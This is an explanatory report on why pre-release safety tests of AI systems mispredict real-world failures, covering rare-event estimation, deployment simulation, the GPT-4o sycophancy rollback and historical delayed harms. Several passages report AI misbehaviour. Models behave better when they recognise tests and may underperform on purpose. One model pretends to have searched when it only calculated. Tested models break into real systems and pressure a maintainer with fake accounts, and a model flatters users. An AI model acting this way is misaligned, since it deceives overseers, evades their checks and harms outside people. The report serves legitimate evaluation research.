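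The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures in use under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any answer that should have been a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer that reports a clean record should therefore say which definition it used.

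### When a rare kind of input is missing from the tests

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a related formula for the chance that a rare kind of input is missing from the tests but appears in use. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous advice only when someone refers to a medicine by an obscure regional brand name, which testers may never try.

Let e be the share of all inputs that are of the rare kind. One random test misses it with probability 1 − e, so m tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. In the same way, N real uses all avoid it with probability (1 − e)ᴺ, so it comes up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. The chance of both a miss in testing and an appearance in use is

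(1 − e)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − e)ᴺ]

If the brand name appears in 1 in 10 million questions, 100,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it. In a billion uses it would come up about 100 times, so the second factor is almost exactly 1. The developer therefore has a 99% chance of clean tests followed by failures in use, about 100 of them if the chatbot fails every time the name appears. The developer would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of including even one such question.

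| Share of inputs that are dangerous | Chance that 100,000 tests miss them and a billion uses include them | Expected number in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 63% | 1 |

Tests of this size reliably catch common dangers but usually miss those that occur at most about once in a million inputs. Over a billion uses, many of these rare dangers are almost certain to occur. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

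The formula assumes that tests and real uses are random draws from the same pool of inputs. If the testers' questions never include regional brand names, the first factor is 1, no matter how many tests they run.

Testers who deliberately look for failures, a practice known as red teaming, might find the brand-name problem in an afternoon, but they still wouldn't know how often it would occur in use. They can also find failures too rare to matter and miss others because they looked in the wrong place.

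### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

A simple count treats all harmless answers alike, but some questions bring a model much closer to a harmful answer than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those differences to forecast failures that never occurred in testing.

The researchers first measure the probability p that each test query produces a harmful answer. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and otherwise they ask the same question many times. They then convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p, and take the ten queries with the highest scores. They plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict record floods, suggests that these points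 will often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest 1 in 100 queries each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has halved from −6 to −3, and on a straight line it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would then have at least a 10⁻¹·⁵ chance, or about 3%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 18%. A developer who asked 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers.

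Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a harmful response. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. This standard is loose because a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would pass if the true value were 1 in 100. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

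The largest deployments in these experiments were a thousand times the size of the tests. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would mean extrapolating a thousand times further. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales but have not checked it there. They also drew the test queries and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails.

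Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the forecast depends on the line staying straight far beyond the test data and on the tests including the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested.

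Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while the 891 prompts that stood in for real use usually contained at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far rarer. But in a run without the usual safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Developers who use this training therefore need to check that the model has become safer as well as more predictable. The researchers have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

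### Making rare failures common enough to measure

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one question. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then use importance sampling, which means they sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model is to produce it.

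Suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated rate for the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. In experiments, Angell and colleagues could estimate rates about that low from 500 samples. Their results matched those of direct sampling, which took 10 to 20 times as many samples.

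They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a 1-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but one rewording raised the chance to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will answer people who ask the same thing differently. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

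*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how much safety training has reduced a particular failure. Its main example is a model retrained to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. The original and retrained models typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs each, so the rule of three gave both the same upper bound on the failure rate, 1.5 in 1,000. The tests therefore could not show whether the training had helped. Finding out by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand runs.

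One shortcut is to reverse the change that training made and push the model further in the unsafe direction until it fails often. In one batch of 1,024 runs, the altered model failed 124 times. Testers then use the word probabilities in those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as they move back towards the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 and required grading about 1,000 runs. But testers need the model from both before and after training, and they must have already defined the failure they are looking for. The method also assumes that the trend they measure continues all the way back to the trained model.

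Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in failure.

For rare inputs, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, developed a method that works without access to a model's internals, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models. They generated artificial prompts by a fixed random procedure and looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top tenth of prompts produced answers of at least 878 tokens. They generated more prompts from that group and found that a tenth of them reached 1,719 tokens. A tenth of the next group reached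 8,118, and about a third of the last group reached 20,000. The estimated probability is the product of these shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 prompts. Simple random testing with that many prompts would have found about one such answer. Other runs needed as few as 200 prompts, and the lowest probabilities were around 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. They also caution that their results don't estimate how often users will see the problem, because changing how the prompts were generated changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

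*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar chain of probabilities to estimate rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. It warns that a shift in inputs, whether accidental or caused by an attacker, can make rare failures much more common.

### Testing on real conversations

Testers can make test inputs resemble real ones by taking them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next answer. An AI grader then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they measured how often each kind occurred in real use.

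The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real product. The forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

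Using more realistic inputs doesn't remove the limits set by the number of tests. Williams and colleagues could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, the same as the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 clean tests. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance is about 10%. A new model may also attract new uses that old conversations don't contain, and many tests differ from real use in kind as well as in number.

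### How driverless cars accumulated enough evidence

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

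The lower figure comes from the rule of three. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's benchmark for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. According to GlobalSpec, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles by then.

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In data up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. These differences are far too large to be chance.

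Waymo estimated the human rate from police crash records and mileage data in the cities where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo didn't adjust the human rate of serious injuries. It counted its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

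The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles were fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But the reduction relative to human drivers was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the estimated human rate was 2.7 times higher in San Francisco. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

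Driverless cars had an advantage over chatbots here, because a serious crash is hard to miss and police already kept records for comparison.

Waymo's data still cannot show how much its cars reduce deaths. Its published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and at RAND's benchmark rate human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Even a record with no deaths would give slightly less than 95% confidence that the cars have a lower death rate. RAND's benchmark also covers all roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has since suspended driverless trips. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads a limitation of the data.

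The safer Waymo's cars are, the fewer miles it needs to show that their death rate is below the human rate. If their rate were only 20% lower, it would take about 5 billion miles to show the difference. Over that distance, we would expect about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the lower one. If deaths have fallen as steeply as serious injuries, a record of one death in 435 million miles would be enough. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by March 2026 and added about 50 million in the next three months, so it could reach 435 million in 2027. By then the cars will probably be running newer software, so the older miles will be weaker evidence about how they drive.

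## Why do tests before release mispredict what happens in real use?

Running more tests gives a tighter limit on a system's failure rate, but only for the conditions the testers reproduced. If the questions, users or software differ after release, a million tests without a failure can mislead a developer as badly as a thousand. Researchers say such tests lack validity, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to. This is one of the main causes of the evaluation gap, the difference between test results and what happens in real use.

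### Tests that measure something other than the harm

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways its scores can mislead. If the developer trained the model on the same questions, a high score partly reflects memory. On a multiple-choice test, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut that wouldn't work on a real problem. These faults make a system look better than it is, but a badly designed test can also make it look worse.

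Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that OpenAI's health chatbot, ChatGPT Health, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%). The answers covered four cases in 16 variations each. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much such results depend on the test. In the original test, as in an exam, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and could not ask questions.

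Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models an asthma emergency with the same medical details 50 times, 25 in which the model had to choose a lettered answer and 25 in which it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 lettered runs and in all 25 of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 out of 25 to 25 out of 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

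They then ran six models on 60 of the original cases, and the effect reversed. Rewriting the cases as ordinary patient messages and letting the models answer freely lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 81.8% to 78.7%. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers graded as not urgent enough rose from 17% to 50%. But all of those answers recommended same-day care, which the graders counted as care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of the free-form answers also told the patient to seek more urgent help if a further check or symptom showed it was needed, and a single-message test cannot show what the patient would have done next.

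This doesn't show that the chatbots are safe, because an appointment later the same day may be too late for a severe asthma attack. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable where they work. But if changing the test format alone can raise the measured failure rate from 17% to 50%, a regulator cannot interpret the rate without knowing how closely the format resembles real use.

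Standard tests can also miss a harm completely. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to reinforce a user's false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. According to Bengio and colleagues, the warm models' rates of errors such as unsafe medical advice were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Models retrained to sound colder were at least as accurate as before, which suggests that warmth caused the errors. Yet the warm models did almost as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks and refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who checked only those results would have concluded that the change was harmless.

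### Users who do not follow a script

Even a test with the right medical questions can mislead if it leaves out the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the possible conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

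The models did well at naming a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. Most of that success disappeared when people used the models.

| Situation | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario and answers alone | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a participant and mentions a condition | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
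| The participant gives a final answer | less than 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

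The second, larger drop occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

People in the comparison group, who used their normal sources, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people who used a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, which every group got wrong more often than right. The chatbots therefore brought no benefit over normal sources in this study, although their scores alone suggested a large one.

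Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted this result. They scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also had GPT-4o play the patient, a common way to test chatbots without recruiting people. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. The simulated patients were also too consistent, choosing the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

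The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. OpenAI says newer models ask more follow-up questions, which could reduce the first drop by getting users to report more symptoms. But the extra questions wouldn't necessarily help users recognise the right suggestion. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will lead users to make better decisions.

### Changes after the test

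Developers often test a model with one set of tools and instructions and release it with another. Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI team that forecast misbehaviour by replaying old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, measured the effect of such differences. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the misbehaviour rates in real use had to come from the test environment. Their worst forecast for that model had been wrong by a factor of 21. If the test environment had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was test software that differed from the product's, and they have since changed it.

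Many products also combine several models with outside data and other automated systems. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that parts that work on their own may still fail together. For example, a chatbot may summarise medical records correctly but receive the wrong patient's records from another program, which no test of the chatbot alone would reveal.

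Users change as well. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour over time and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI had adjusted the models' instructions during those periods, so changes in users don't account for all of the variation. But forecasts were also less accurate when the test data was older. Those based on recent conversations were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for those based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024.

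Some systems keep learning from their users. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users taught it to post racist messages. Developers now more often use feedback to train the next version, which makes the change slower and harder to notice. If each weekly update raised the rate of some bad answer by 5%, a test of 10,000 questions that found 100 bad answers one week would find about 105 the next, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After a year of such updates, the rate would be almost 13 times as high (1.05⁵²). As with marginal risk, the remedy is to compare each version with a fixed baseline.

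### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had passed its tests, but it made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

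The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

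Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The results of its tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of ordinary users, and their ratings, preferences and usage, compared with those for the existing version, suggested that they liked it.

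The only warning came from in-house experts who talk to each new model before release to check its behavior. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI released the update because the results from tests and users were good, despite the experts' vague unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

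OpenAI's user trial failed because it measured whether people liked the answers. People can enjoy sycophancy, at least for a while, so a more sycophantic model could get a better result. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. In its first account of the episode, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

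The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it ran the model on its own systems and many users had clearly noticed the change. A smaller shift in the same direction might have gone unnoticed for months.

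OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is expert judgement and the user trial looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an earlier trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. But it did not say how much expert unease would stop a release. Experts will sometimes be uneasy about harmless updates too, and OpenAI will again have to judge the next doubtful case under commercial pressure.

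OpenAI also acknowledged that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of its safety work. Flattery and excessive agreement that would only irritate someone doing office work can harm someone who asks whether to stop taking their medication.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own past work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

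A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to being tested in about 27% of cases in one group of tests for deceptive behaviour, 1.2% in another group of tests, and 0.018% in real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that such reasoning was more likely to affect the model's decisions in those tests than in replayed conversations. Bengio and colleagues report that models have performed below their real ability in some experiments, which could hide a dangerous skill.

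Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 in 1,000 of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99.9% of tests correctly, its failure rate during testing is 1 in a million. A developer who runs 100,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers, even though users will get one in about every 1,000 conversations.

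Improvements in test results are also hard to interpret when models can recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising the test.

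### Harm before any release decision

Some harm can happen before a company decides whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Employees may use such a system to write code or run experiments, which can give it access to the company's computers, where it could delete files or leak passwords.

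A test can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. During one test, an unreleased OpenAI model carried out the break-in at Hugging Face described earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This is the opposite of recognising a test, and it is dangerous because a model that mistakes the real world for a simulation may take harmful actions it would otherwise avoid.

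The scenario the UK AI Security Institute replayed was another such case. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and it says no harm resulted.

A company therefore needs to assess the risk before it lets employees use a model or starts a dangerous test, as well as before release. Testers may have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, which makes it more important to check that the test environment is isolated.

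### What better tests can fix

Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations, recruiting real users or testing the finished product, but each method addresses only some of the causes above.

| Cause of the wrong prediction | Replaying real conversations | Studies with real users | Tests of the finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test measures something other than the harm | Helps only if graders look for the harm | Removed if the study measures the harm itself | Remains |
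| Users behave unlike test scripts | Partly removed, since users cannot react to the new model | Largely removed | Remains unless real people take part |
| Tools, memory or settings differ | Remains unless developers reproduce them | Removed if people use the finished product | Removed until the next update |
| Users or conditions change later | Reduced by using recent conversations | Remains | Remains |
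| The system keeps learning | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The model recognises the test | Largely removed | Probably reduced | Depends on the inputs |

Williams and colleagues call their method of replaying conversations "Deployment Simulation". It is especially useful for keeping models from recognizing that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The method also predicts large changes fairly well. In 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became more or less common in real use by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. OpenAI's set of prompts chosen for their difficulty did so in 7, which is about what chance would produce. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, although the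 worst errors were much larger.

Tools are harder to simulate. A coding system may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to prevent. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They then used another model to identify the real coding session in pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, it chose the simulated session in only 11.6% of pairs. After they gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to the network, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI used this approach to assess GPT-5.5 before its employees began using it for coding, and found more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4 in most categories.

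The method's basic limit is that it reuses the user's side of past conversations. Williams and colleagues generated only the model's next answer, so they could not see whether the user would have believed it, misunderstood it or asked something else. Replaying conversations would not have revealed the second drop in the medical study, where people failed to pick out the right suggestion. It might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only if OpenAI had told the graders to look for it or an open-ended search had found it. The sample also left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, any of which might involve different risks.

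Outside researchers don't have access to recent private conversations. Using older public conversations, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is high enough to suggest where to look for problems, but too low for a regulator to base a decision on.

Studies with real users can show what people do with an answer, and they don't have to be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost much more. But the results depend on what the researchers measure. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI made them more productive, although it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. A survey or a trial that counted thumbs-up ratings would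 have reported a benefit. A developer therefore has to decide which harm to look for and then measure it directly, for example by checking whether users chose the right level of care.

People in a study may also behave differently from people in real trouble. Someone paid a small amount to read about a headache is calmer than someone who has one at three in the morning, and may be less careful. Bean and colleagues suggest starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only when a system does well in them. Even a realistic study will miss effects that take years of use to appear if it lasts only a few weeks.

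Tests of the finished product should include the memory, tools and hidden instructions that users will get. Outsiders can run many of these tests with only the product itself, but they may be unable to tell which part caused a failure. Results also become outdated when the product changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. Bean and colleagues needed almost eight weeks just to collect their data, so a developer that ran a similar study on each version would get the results only shortly before the next version replaced it.

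## Why do some harms take years to appear?

Some harms are missing from early evidence because they haven't happened yet. Others begin soon after people start using a product, but nobody connects them with it for years. Researchers planning a study need to know which kind to expect. A larger or better-designed study could find a harm sooner if people are only slow to recognise it, but if the harm arises late, researchers have to wait for it or find an early sign that it is coming.

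Four historical cases show how long each stage can take:

| Case | First use | First prominent warning | Accepted proof | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, a hormone drug given in pregnancy | 1940s | 1953 | 1971 | US warning against use in pregnancy in 1971, later bans elsewhere |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1970s | US reductions from 1973, complete phase-out in 1995 |
| Vioxx, a painkiller | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | Withdrawn by its maker in 2004 |
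| Social media and mental health | 2004 (Facebook) | 2011 | Still disputed | Australian ban on accounts for under-16s from December 2025 |

### Latency

From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* reports that trials in 1953 found the drug ineffective in certain groups of mothers, and harmful, but marketing continued. In 1971 the American doctor Arthur Herbst and two colleagues described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that almost never occurs at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. The US drug regulator warned against using DES in pregnancy later that year, though some other countries took much longer.

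No study, however large, could have found this cancer in 1955, because the daughters were still small children. Long latency also means that many more people are exposed before anyone knows of the danger. Suppose 100,000 women a year take a drug whose harm appears after 20 years. By the time doctors see the first cases, two million women have taken it, and new cases will continue to appear for 20 years after the last prescription.

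The harm was recognized quickly once the cancers appeared. The agency's *More or less precaution?* notes that a handful of very rare cancers was enough to prompt action. A product with no benefit isn't worth even an unknown risk, so regulators could have prevented many of the cancers, without predicting them, by acting on the evidence that DES did not work.

Harms can be delayed for social as well as biological reasons. A pupil who has a chatbot write their essays from the age of 12 might get good marks for years, and researchers who graded those essays would see an improvement. The pupil might discover that they write poorly on their own only when a first job requires writing without help.

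### Accumulation

Lead builds up in the body, so small daily amounts can add up to poisoning. In 1923, American garages began selling petrol with a lead additive that stopped engines from igniting fuel too early. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes how a chemist had warned the US Public Health Service a year earlier that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked one of the companies involved whether it had considered the danger of gradual poisoning.

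In 1925, after several workers who made the lead additive for petrol had died, the Surgeon General held a conference on its safety. One public health official argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the harm would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

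An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease even at the low levels it had seen. It called for further research, which the Public Health Service never carried out.

A simple model shows why seven months was too short. Suppose a person absorbs one unit of lead a year and the body removes 10% of its store each year. The store eventually levels off at 10 units, but a study that ended after seven months would have observed less than 6% of that amount.

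Needleman's study, published in 1979, measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead had lower IQs. Industry representatives dismissed an average difference of five points as small. But if IQ follows the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a five-point fall in the average raises the share of children below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8%. Among a million children, that is about 25,000 more with a severe disadvantage.

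The US Environmental Protection Agency began reducing lead in petrol in 1973 to protect health. Car makers also needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters in their new models. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000.

### Feedback between a person and a system

A system that adapts to its users can strengthen a small effect over time. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be sympathetic and plausible, but over many conversations the chatbot may learn which explanation the user accepts and keep offering it, making other explanations harder for the user to consider.

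Social media feeds create similar loops by learning what people click on. Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tighten the loop, because a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection instead of choosing among existing posts. It can also infer and remember what the user fears, and use what it learned about their marriage when they ask about work. Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis and do not claim to have measured the difference.

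Short studies can badly underestimate a feedback effect. Suppose using a chatbot shifts a person's opinion by one unit in the first week, and each week's shift leads to another 90% as large the following week. The total will approach 10 units, but a four-week study would find only 3.4. Feedback can also correct the shift, for example if the user shows the conversation to a friend who disagrees.

### Lost skills and lost alternatives

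Some harms become possible only once people can no longer manage without a product. Suppose a translation agency adopts an AI system, and each year 4% of its translators leave and are replaced by people who have never worked without it. The share of staff who can do the work unaided falls to 96% after one year and 44% after 20 years, even if none of the original translators loses any skill. Testing the same translators every year would miss this change, because it comes from staff turnover.

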